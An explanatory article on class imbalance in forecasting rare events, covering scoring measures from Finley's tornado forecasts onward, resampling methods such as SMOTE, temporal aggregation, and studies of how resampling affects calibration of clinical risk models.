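# Class imbalance in forecasting rare events: what resampling and temporal aggregation do to the detection of large events

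## How rare events distort training and scoring

A data set has class imbalance when one outcome is far more common than the other. Many of the events people most want to forecast are rare. Rivers stay within their banks on nearly every day of the record, large solar flares seldom occur, most countries are at peace in most months, and most patients survive surgery. A classifier (a program that learns from past cases which new ones are likely to end in a flood, a flare or a death) therefore trains mostly on cases in which nothing happened. The imbalance affects both what the classifier learns and the scores people use to judge its forecasts, so a useless forecast can score very well.

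An event, or positive, is a case in which the outcome of interest happens, and a non-event, or negative, is a case in which it does not. The base rate is the share of cases that are events, and the imbalance ratio is the number of non-events per event. Writers disagree about what counts as severe imbalance. Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*, call events extremely rare at a base rate below 1% and very rare between 1% and 5%. According to *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026), surveys typically set the threshold for severe imbalance at a ratio of 50:1 or 100:1, while Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, uses "extremely" only for ratios above 1000:1. None of these labels reflects the number of events, which matters at least as much.

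Forecasters commonly respond to class imbalance either by resampling, which changes the mix of events and non-events in the training data, or by temporal aggregation, which merges short time steps into longer ones. Both make the numbers look better, but that does not show whether either helps detect the largest events, which tend to do the most damage. Testing this requires scores that class imbalance does not inflate.

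### Finley's tornado forecasts

The problem with scoring became apparent in 1884. That March, Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each time, he stated whether conditions in a district would be favourable for tornadoes over a period of 8 or 16 hours, and he treated the two answers as "tornado" and "no tornado". In July he published his results for March to May, in which more than 95% of the forecasts were correct. In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) pools these forecasts into one table.

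| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right, counting both hits and correct negatives, which here was 2,708 of 2,803, or 96.6%. In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate, with 2,752 correct forecasts, or 98.2%. A letter in *Science* had made the same point in August, attributing such forecasts to an "ignoramus in tornado studies" (Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*).

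Other measures do distinguish Finley's forecasts from the ignoramus's. Recall, also called probability of detection, is the share of events for which the forecaster raised an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by an event. The false positive rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster raised an alarm. The true skill statistic (TSS) is recall minus the false positive rate.

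| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Recall | 28 / 51 = 54.9% | 0% |
| Precision | 28 / 100 = 28% | undefined, as there are no alarms |
| False positive rate | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% | 0% |
| TSS | 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523 | 0 |

Some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts. Finley thought his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, and a tornado that nobody reported counted as a non-event in the table.

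The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the TSS that November in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a fraction $i$ of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random had made the rest. If the guesser raises alarms with probability $r$, recall is $i + (1-i)r$ and the false positive rate is $(1-i)r$, so the difference between them is $i$. Finley's table is what one would expect if 52% of the forecasts were infallible and the rest were guesses, with an alarm in about one guess out of eighteen. Always forecasting yes or always forecasting no scores zero, and random guessing scores zero on average. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026), a paper on scoring forecasts, recommends the measure for rare events partly for that reason.

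Ebert and Milne argue that the TSS is the only score in the forecasting literature that is adequate for rare and severe events. One reason they give is that forecasts should be judged against what happened. The TSS takes its two proportions from the columns of the table, the tornadoes and non-tornadoes that occurred, whereas precision takes its proportion from a row, the alarms Finley raised. Their other reason is that the TSS penalizes misses more than false alarms when events are rare. In Finley's table, each miss lowers the TSS by 1/51 and each false alarm by 1/2,752, so one miss lowers it as much as 54 false alarms do. Ebert and Milne think this is right because an avalanche without a warning is usually worse than a false alarm.

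This is an odd way to choose a weight, though, because 54 is just the imbalance ratio and would be the same however much damage the tornadoes did. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, notes that the TSS approaches recall when events are rare. If Finley had raised 500 alarms and caught 45 of the 51 tornadoes, his TSS would have risen to 0.72 but his precision would have fallen to 9%. Some users would accept that many false alarms, but others would start ignoring the alarms, which is a good reason to publish precision next to the TSS.

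Precision has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on the base rate. Writing $p$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and is applied to 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the 100 events and raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 non-events, so its precision is 90/585, or 15%. On test data with equal numbers of events and non-events, the same classifier would have a precision of 95%. Balancing the test data along with the training data therefore produces a much higher precision than users will get when events are this rare.

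### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Finley's forecasts were yes or no, but most classifiers now give a probability. The user chooses a decision threshold, the probability above which an alarm goes out. Every cell of the forecast table depends on that threshold. Lowering it catches more events but also produces more false alarms.

*Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, explains that probability forecasts can be judged only over many cases. If it pours after a forecast of 5%, the forecast may still have been a good one. The usual summary is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of flooding should have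 a flood.

The Brier score can also make an uninformative forecast look good. At Finley's base rate of 1.8%, a forecaster who says "1.8%" every time scores 0.0179, which looks close to perfect. Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, the proportional improvement over that constant forecast. If Finley's alarms are treated as probabilities of 100% and his all-clears as 0%, his Brier score is the share of forecasts that were wrong, 0.0339, nearly twice as bad as the constant forecast. Keeping the same warnings but changing the probabilities to 28% for each alarm and 0.9% for each all-clear, the frequencies with which tornadoes followed, lowers the score to 0.0153, which is 14% better than the constant forecast. This slightly overstates Finley's skill, because the frequencies come from the same table as the score.

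### A low base rate and a shortage of events

Weiss compares two data sets with the same 100:1 ratio of non-events to events. One has 10,000 events and 1,000,000 non-events, and the other has 10 events and 1,000 non-events. Events in the larger set are rare only relative to non-events, and there are plenty to learn from. The smaller set also has a shortage of events. A low base rate and a shortage of events are separate problems, and a method that corrects one may not help with the other.

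A low base rate keeps probabilities low even when they are correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event after a warning sign equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears before events than before non-events. Finley's alarms had a likelihood ratio of 21 (54.9% divided by 2.6%), but even this strong evidence raised the chance of a tornado only from 1.8% to 28%. The chance would have passed 50% only if the likelihood ratio had exceeded 54, which is the imbalance ratio. A perfectly calibrated classifier with Finley's information and a decision threshold of 0.5 would therefore never have raised an alarm, and this would have been the right choice if the goal was accuracy.

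Lowering the threshold fixes this without any change to the training data. The best threshold depends on the measure: it is 0.5 for accuracy and the base rate for the TSS. When one miss lowers the TSS as much as 54 false alarms do, raising an alarm improves the expected score whenever the odds of an event are better than 1 to 54.

This assumes that the classifier has learned roughly correct probabilities, but imbalance can interfere with that too. Weiss describes how this happens in decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions. The usual rule for choosing a question weights each branch by the number of cases in it, so a small branch that contains only events has little influence on the choice. A branch with no training cases gets the label of the more common class. In neural networks, the non-events dominate the early updates. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning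 Dynamics* (2026) tracked the two classes separately during training and found that recall on the rarer class fell to 0% in the early passes through the data before it recovered. The effect was slight on a few data sets, which fits the older view that imbalance does little harm where the classes are well separated.

Weiss also reports results from 26 data sets. At imbalance ratios between 5:1 and 10:1, the error rate on the rarer class was more than ten times that on the more common one. A threshold of 0.5 produces some of this gap on its own, so not all of it reflects a failure of learning.

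Changing the decision threshold does not make up for a shortage of events. Logistic regression expresses the log-odds of an event as a weighted sum of the predictors, with weights estimated from the data. In *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Wang (2020) proved that as the data set grows and the base rate shrinks towards zero, the variance of these estimates falls in proportion to $1/n_1$, where $n_1$ is the number of events, rather than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of all cases. With 100 events, the weights can therefore be estimated about as precisely from a hundred thousand cases as from a million, and halving the standard error takes four times as many events.

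Wang's formulas also give the precision lost by discarding non-events. Suppose an analyst keeps every event and a random $k$ non-events for each, and corrects for the changed mix. In the simplest case, where the predictors carry no signal, the variance of the estimates is $1 + 1/k$ times what the full data would give. It doubles at one non-event per event, rises by 10% at ten and by 1% at a hundred. An analyst can therefore discard most of a very large set of non-events with little loss of precision, but the common practice of cutting down to equal numbers is wasteful. *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (2024) extends the result to a wider family of models. Wang also found that repeating the events instead takes more computation and may make the estimates less precise.

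These theorems apply when there are many events and the data follow the model. The problem is worse with ten events and fifty predictors. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026) discusses a 2007 result by the statistician Art Owen. As the number of non-events grows and the number of events stays fixed, the events influence the regression only through their average, so ten floods affect it no more than one average flood would.

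### Small events and large ones

Events are also imbalanced by size, with small ones far outnumbering large ones. Suppose a record contains 99,000 non-events, 1,000 small events and 10 large ones. If a forecaster drops non-events at random until 1,010 are left, the ratio of non-events to events falls from 98:1 to 1:1, but there are still 10 large events and 100 small ones for each of them. If the forecaster instead uses every event 98 times, the training data contain 980 large events, but these are 98 copies of each of the original 10.

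A classifier can miss every large event and still have high ordinary recall. If it catches all 1,000 small events and misses all ten large ones, its recall is 1,000/1,010, or 99%, for much the same reason that the ignoramus has an accuracy of 98%. Large-event recall, which counts only events above a stated size, is zero in this example. A forecaster could also raise the size threshold, the magnitude above which something counts as an event, so that only the ten large ones qualify. The small events then count as non-events, and the imbalance ratio becomes 10,000:1.

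The imbalance between small and large events does less harm when the large ones resemble the small ones. Suppose a record contains a thousand minor floods and ten great ones. If great floods have the same precursors as minor ones, only stronger, a classifier can learn most of what it needs from the minor floods, and the great ones may even be the easiest to detect. If great floods develop differently, the classifier has to learn to detect them from ten cases.

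Weiss gives the medical example of a class "sick" that contains many people with colds and a few with botulism. He cites experiments in which a learner mastered a class with rare subgroups only when both the two classes and the subgroups were balanced. The experiments used artificial data because the subgroups in real data are unknown. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) recounts a stronger claim by Jo and Japkowicz, that these small subgroups are the main problem and class imbalance merely produces them. Forecasters of floods or flares, however, usually have a record of each past event's size, so they could balance the events by size.

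Ten large events are also too few to measure a classifier's recall precisely. CAWCR's guide to forecast verification describes confidence intervals as the usual way to express the uncertainty of a score. If a classifier catches 8 of 10 events, the exact binomial 95% interval for its recall is 44% to 97%, whereas if it catches 800 of 1,000, the interval is 77% to 82%. A second classifier that catches 5 of a different ten events looks much worse but may not be. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.35 for the difference.

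Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the events as independent. Floods and flares come in clusters, and a single storm or active region on the Sun may produce several of the ten. Adding more data improves the estimates only slowly. In *Radar Maxima*, a year of forecasts allowed only limited verification at 5 mm of rain an hour, and statistical significance fell further at higher size thresholds.

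### What the remedies do

Undersampling drops some non-events from the training data, while oversampling repeats events or adds synthetic ones. According to Weiss, simple undersampling may discard useful cases, and repeating events lengthens training and makes overfitting more likely because the classifier draws its boundaries tightly around the copies.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, is an attempt to avoid that overfitting. In the vocabulary of *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), the method takes a real event (the seed), picks one of its nearest neighbours among the other events (the partner), and places a new event at a random point on the line between them:

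$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{seed}} + \lambda\,(x_{\text{partner}} - x_{\text{seed}}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

If the seed is a flood after 40 mm of rain on soil at 60% saturation, the partner is a flood after 60 mm at 80%, and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the synthetic flood follows 45 mm at 65%. In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) compared this interpolation with simply repeating rare cases, using decision trees on mammography data. At high rates of repetition, the trees grew much larger than with SMOTE and recognised fewer of the rare cases.

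SMOTE is less encouraging for large events because it places synthetic events on line segments between recorded ones, so it never creates an event more extreme, on any measurement, than those already on record. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* proves that when there are fewer events than predictors, adding points between events also leaves directions in which the events do not vary at all. With ten events and fifty predictors, there are 41 such directions, no matter how many synthetic points are added.

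Class weighting leaves the data unchanged and penalizes errors on events more heavily than errors on non-events during training. In logistic regression, each case adds a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to what happened, and a weight of 54 multiplies the penalty for every event by 54. The total penalty is the same as if each event appeared in the data 54 times. All of these methods push forecast probabilities above the true frequencies unless someone corrects them, and none adds new observations. Weiss thinks resampling mostly masks the weakness of algorithms that handle imbalance badly, though he concedes that it performs competitively in practice.

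Temporal aggregation merges short time steps into longer ones, and the result depends on the operator used. For example, suppose 25 mm of rain falls in one hour of a day and 1 mm falls in each of the other 23, while on another day 2 mm falls every hour. Summing the hourly values gives 48 mm for both days, but taking the maximum gives 25 mm for the first and 2 mm for the second.

| Operator | Day with one burst | Steady day |
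|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 mm per hour | 2 mm per hour |
| Sum | 48 mm | 48 mm |
| Maximum | 25 mm in an hour | 2 mm in an hour |
| Did any hour exceed 20 mm? | yes | no |

The mean and the sum are the same for a day of steady rain and a day with a short burst if the total rainfall is equal. That is fine for monitoring a slowly filling reservoir, but it hides the burst that floods an underpass. The maximum preserves the size of the burst. The yes-or-no operator records only whether a burst occurred, so an hour of 25 mm and an hour of 90 mm become the same event.

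Aggregating to longer time steps raises the base rate, but it leaves the shortage of events unchanged or makes it worse. Suppose that ten hours in a year exceed 20 mm, each on a different day. The hourly base rate is 10 in 8,760, or 0.11%. Under the yes-or-no operator, the daily base rate is 10 in 365, or 2.7%, but there are still only ten events. If the same ten hours had fallen on four days, there would be only four daily events.

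Resampling changes the training data, whereas aggregating the target changes what is being forecast. After undersampling, a model still predicts whether an event will occur in the next hour, and it can still be tested on data with the original class proportions. After hours are merged into days, it predicts only whether an event will occur at some time tomorrow. The forecast window, the period in which an event must occur for the forecast to count as correct, has grown from one hour to 24. Merging only the predictors, for instance by using yesterday's total rainfall in an hourly forecast, leaves the window at one hour. Weiss counts redefining the problem among the legitimate ways to deal with imbalance, on the understanding that the new problem is not equivalent to the old one. Hourly and daily scores are therefore not comparable. If a model forecasts a cloudburst for three o'clock and it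 comes at four, hourly scoring counts a false alarm and a miss, while daily scoring counts a hit.

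## Clinical risk models: resampling compared with moving the threshold

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer some outcome, such as death in intensive care. Doctors use the probability itself to decide whom to refer for surgery or what to tell a family, so medical statisticians pay close attention to calibration. Several groups have tested whether resampling achieves anything that lowering the decision threshold would not. They found that it nearly always doesn't for logistic regression and usually doesn't for more flexible models.

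### What undersampling does to a probability

Take a group of patients with identical predictors, a fraction $p$ of whom have the event. An analyst who keeps every event but only a random fraction $s$ of the non-events leaves the number of events in the group unchanged and multiplies the number of non-events by $s$. This divides the odds of an event by $s$. If $p'$ is the probability in the thinned data, then

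$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{s\,p'}{1-p'+s\,p'}.$$

The second equation converts the output of a model trained on undersampled data into a probability for the real population. *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) derives a correction of this kind and shows how to adjust the decision threshold to match.

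Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have the event, a base rate of 1%. To balance the data fully, the analyst keeps 100 of the 9,900 non-events, so $s$ is 1/99 and every patient's odds rise 99-fold.

| Real probability | Probability after full balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 96% |

A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced data therefore selects the same patients as a threshold of 1% on the original data. Because the conversion keeps the patients in the same order, every other threshold also has a counterpart, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) should not change. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

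Repeating every event $m$ times multiplies the odds by $m$, so the same formula applies with $s = 1/m$. Class weighting has the same effect. In logistic regression, the change appears in the intercept, the constant term in the log-odds, which rises by $\ln(1/s)$, or 4.6 in this example. SMOTE does not fit the formula exactly because it also creates new combinations of predictors.

All this assumes that the model recovers the right probabilities from any training data, but real models only approximate them. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gave a theorem for changing the share of non-events in the training data so that a standard classifier makes the best decisions for given costs of error. Elkan then argued that changing this share has little effect on the classifiers that some standard learning methods produce. Whether resampling improves or worsens a particular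 model's ranking therefore has to be tested.

### The test on logistic regression

According to the algebra, resampling should push probabilities too high, and moving the threshold should change recall and the false positive rate much as resampling does. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested both hypotheses in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They simulated 24 combinations of training set size (2,500 or 5,000 patients), number of predictors (3, 6, 12 or 24) and base rate (30%, 10% or 1%). The predictors were independent and equally strong, and the true model had an AUC of about 0.75.

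For each situation, they drew 2,000 training sets and prepared four versions of each: one unchanged, one undersampled, one with repeated events and one with SMOTE. The last three versions had equal numbers of events and non-events. They fitted two models to every version, ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero to limit overfitting. They scored the models on 100,000 new patients with the original base rate.

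Resampling never raised the median AUC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when the base rate was low, the training set was small and there were many predictors. This fits Wang's result that keeping one non-event per event can double the variance of the estimates. With 2,500 patients and a base rate of 1%, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events, and ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors sometimes failed to converge on so few patients.

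The study measured calibration with the calibration intercept, the amount by which all the forecast log-odds would have to shift to match the observed outcomes. An intercept of zero is ideal, and a negative intercept means that the forecasts were too high. The intercept stayed between −0.05 and 0.03 for the untreated models. After resampling, it was close to minus the logarithm of the imbalance ratio, as the formula predicts.

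| Base rate | Predicted intercept after full balancing | Median intercepts in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |

SMOTE, and to a lesser extent repetition, also made the forecasts too extreme, with high risks too high relative to low ones. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, is below 1 when forecasts are too extreme.

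At a threshold of 0.5 and a base rate of 1%, the models trained without resampling had a median recall of zero, as a calibrated classifier with Finley's information would have had. Lowering the threshold to the base rate raised recall about as much as resampling did, although people usually cite the zero recall as proof that imbalance ruins a classifier.

The researchers also used real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near the ovary, which was malignant in 658 of them (20%). All the women had undergone surgery, so the diagnosis was based on tissue. The models used each woman's age, the diameter of the tumour and the number of small projections inside it. The researchers trained the models on 2,695 women and made forecasts for the other 674, 140 of whom had cancer.

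The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 under all four treatments. At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained without resampling caught about 30% of the cancers, with a false positive rate of 4%. Either lowering their threshold to 0.192 (the base rate in the training data) or resampling and keeping the threshold at 0.5 raised recall to 69% to 75% and the false positive rate to 22% to 26%. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The formula gives −1.44 for the resampled models.

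An error of that size matters to a doctor who trusts the number. Suppose a doctor refers women to a cancer surgeon when their risk reaches 30%. By the inverse formula, a woman whom the balanced model puts at 30% has a real risk of about 9%. To measure the consequences, the researchers used net benefit, which is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{true positives} - \frac{t}{1-t}\,\text{false positives}\right)$$

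for $N$ patients and a threshold $t$. A doctor who treats at 10% is accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and the factor $t/(1-t)$ charges false positives at that rate. With a threshold of 0.3 or higher, the models trained on resampled data had a negative net benefit, so a doctor using them would have done better to refer nobody.

The simulation somewhat favored the untreated models, because its data followed the logistic equation exactly and so suited logistic regression. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, object that the study covered only logistic regression on tabular data and relied on a fixed threshold of 0.5. The narrow coverage is a real gap, but the objection about the threshold is only partly fair, because the study also tested the untreated models at a lower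 one.

### Flexible models and real patients

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms in 18 situations, with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2% and again 2,000 data sets for each situation. The algorithms included a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes; a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data; and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. At a base rate of 2%, with eight predictors and about 36 events among 1,797 training patients, the median AUCs were as follows.

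| Algorithm | Untreated | Undersampling | Repeating events | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Undersampling greatly improved the support vector machine's ranking of cases and somewhat improved the random forest's, which changing the threshold could not have done. But logistic regression already scored 0.84 without resampling, so an analyst with these data would have gained more by choosing this simpler model than by resampling for a complicated one. The data came from bell-shaped distributions that a linear rule separates well, which favours logistic regression. Carriero and colleagues also tuned the support vector machine less thoroughly than the random forest.

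They repeated the analysis on intensive care records, with 976 patients for training and 33,122 for testing. Resampling lowered the AUC of every algorithm except the support vector machine, and the random forest trained without resampling had the highest AUC. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) used simulations and data from a large stroke trial, and found that both logistic and tree-based models were very poorly calibrated after resampling. Correcting the probabilities mathematically generally improved calibration and left the AUC the same.

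*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from real patients. It uses ten clinical data sets covering more than 600,000 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis survival and death in intensive care, and base rates from about 2% to 35%. The original developers of several published models were invited to retrain them, changing only the class mix. Each model was trained on the original data and on three fully balanced versions.

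The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for repeating events, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. AUC fell most where events were scarce. In a data set with fewer than 200 cardiovascular deaths, the AUC of a logistic regression fell from 0.73 to 0.65 with undersampling and to 0.62 with SMOTE. Andersen and colleagues also report the PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. In their summary, they give a loss of 0.1 for both undersampling and repeating events, but their results for individual models show a typical loss of about 0.01, so the larger figure may be a mistake.

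Calibration worsened much more. Where the model trained without resampling was well calibrated, the miscalibration caused by undersampling often matched the formula, even for neural networks and boosted trees.

| Outcome | Model | Base rate | Intercept, untreated | Intercept, undersampled | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | Logistic regression | 11.1% | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
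| Self-reported diabetes | Neural network | 13.9% | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.82 |
| Death within 48 hours | Gradient boosting | 4.6% | −0.05 | −3.16 | −3.03 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | XGBoost | 4.0% | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.18 |

In the 48-hour mortality model, undersampling raised the Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. Assigning every patient the base rate of 4.6% would have scored 0.044, so the undersampled model's raw probabilities were less accurate than a constant forecast. The model still ranked patients almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.88 instead of 0.89.

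### Repairing the probabilities afterwards

An analyst who has resampled can correct the probabilities without retraining the model, either with the inverse formula, which needs no extra data, or by estimating one shift of the log-odds from cases with the original class mix. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the second method, which brought the median intercepts of their logistic models back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in the one case where the regression had failed to converge.

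A single shift cannot correct forecasts that are too spread out. Carriero and colleagues found that it fixed the intercepts of all their models but left the slopes unchanged. At a base rate of 2%, the support vector machine had a slope of 0.14 after events were repeated, so its log-odds needed shrinking to about a seventh of their size. Platt scaling handles this by fitting a logistic curve with both an intercept and a slope to the model's scores on cases kept out of training. Isotonic regression is more flexible, replacing the curve with any step function that never gives a higher score a lower probability. However, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) warn in *Beta calibration* that isotonic calibration tends to overfit small data sets.

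In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested both methods on random forests and gradient boosting, using five public data sets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70. The main measure was expected calibration error (ECE). Forecasts are sorted by probability into ten bins, and ECE is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin.

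| Treatment | Average ECE | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Repeating events | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

Class weighting and repetition did much less harm here than the formula would suggest, probably because Liu's forests could keep splitting the data until each branch ended in cases of one class. Such a branch gives the same prediction however many times its cases are counted. Undersampling removes cases, so it changes the branches themselves.

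The worst result came from the data set with a ratio of 70, in which only 34 of 2,417 cases were events. Undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a forest trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But both training sets were balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of the changed mix. The changed mix alone could produce an error this large. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would give every case a 50% chance of being an event. Since only 1.4% of cases were events, its ECE would be 0.486.

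Liu concludes that one recalibration step corrects the miscalibration caused by resampling, with negligible drawbacks. The SMOTE results support the claim that recalibration works, since the ECE fell well below that of the untreated models. But Liu tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression only on the SMOTE models, not on the undersampled ones, where resampling had harmed calibration most. Liu also did not recalibrate the untreated models, although boosting was poorly calibrated even without resampling, so this comparison cannot show whether SMOTE contributed anything to the final result. SMOTE's gain in AUC also disappeared, partly because Liu had to set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration.

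The inverse formula did not help the SMOTE models. For gradient boosting, it raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.026. Liu attributes this to interpolation, which alters the pattern of predictors among the events, while the formula corrects only for their number. The formula may also have overcorrected because SMOTE had hardly shifted the probabilities. On one data set, SMOTE had raised the average ECE only from 0.022 to 0.024. The formula can also fail after undersampling, as *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows for balanced random forests in work on wildfires.

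### Where resampling earns its place

An undisputed advantage of undersampling is that a smaller training set takes less computing. One of the ten clinical data sets holds 3.66 million blood glucose measurements from intensive care, about 68,000 of which are too low. Keeping ten non-events for each of these events would leave a fifth of the data and, by Wang's formula, barely increase the uncertainty of a logistic regression's estimates. The analyst could then restore the probabilities with the inverse formula.

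In the same data set, undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91, the only case in which Andersen and colleagues saw it improve the ranking. They suggest that because there were so many non-events, undersampling them may have changed how the trees split the data. But the PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the improvement probably came from ranking low-risk patients more accurately. Precision seems to have dropped among the patients with the highest forecasts, who would set off the alarms.

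Chen and colleagues offer better evidence for resampling because they tuned the threshold separately for every treatment, so leaving the untreated model at 0.5 could not explain any gain. They chose each threshold to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and repeated each experiment five times. For deaths in intensive care, logistic regression did best untreated, with an F1 of 0.677 against 0.617 for repetition and 0.500 for undersampling. A random forest improved slightly, from 0.755 to 0.764 with repetition and 0.770 with class weighting.

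The largest gain was in finding sentences in medical case reports that describe a drug's side effects. Repeating the events in the training data raised the F1 of BERT, a pretrained language model, from 0.743 to 0.780. Recall rose from 71% to 77% with no loss of precision, so BERT found about ten more of the 171 such sentences in the test set. The F1 gain was only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and the PR-AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.783. Class weighting raised both scores, F1 to 0.758 and PR-AUC to 0.810. Undersampling made BERT worse. SMOTE, which the researchers tried only on the intensive care data, lowered the F1 of every model there.

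Logistic regression also has an apparent exception. Berthe, Druilhet and Léger (2023), in *Prediction model for rare events in longitudinal follow-up and resampling methods*, forecast muscle injuries in a French professional football team before each of its 50 matches in a season, retraining each time on all the data available up to that day. There were 25 non-events for each injury. Repeating the injuries until the ratio was 5:3 raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.78 and the TSS at the best threshold from 0.51 to 0.56. SMOTE lowered the AUC to 0.62, which the researchers attribute to isolated injuries whose synthetic neighbours fell among uninjured players.

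Only 16 injuries occurred that season, so the rise in recall from 75% to 81% amounts to catching 13 injuries instead of 12. Berthe and colleagues also chose the best sampling rate using the same season on which they reported its performance, which favors the method with the most settings to try. The result justifies testing resampling on a small, awkward data set, but it gives little reason to expect resampling to work on another.

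Many other reported gains come from a fixed threshold. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* (2023), a study of readmission among urology patients, is typical. Its abstract reports significantly higher recall in every algorithm after resampling, along with overestimated risks, and concludes that performance improved overall. The formula predicts both effects when the threshold stays fixed. Real improvements in ranking are harder to predict. In *When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (2015), Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found through a theoretical analysis that the benefit of undersampling depends on the number of cases, the degree of imbalance, the variance of the classifier and the probability of the event in the case being forecast.

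### Oversampling before cross-validation

Some published gains from oversampling are artefacts of how the models were tested. In five-fold cross-validation, an analyst divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. In each round, the analyst should oversample only the four training parts. If the analyst oversamples before dividing the data, copies of the same patient end up in both the training and test data.

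This leakage is nearly unavoidable once the imbalance is large. At a ratio of 10:1, full balancing produces about ten copies of each event. When one copy falls in the test part, each of the other nine has roughly an 80% chance of being in the training parts, so the chance that none of them is there is less than one in a million. SMOTE leaks less obviously, by placing synthetic training patients on the line between a real training patient and a real test patient.

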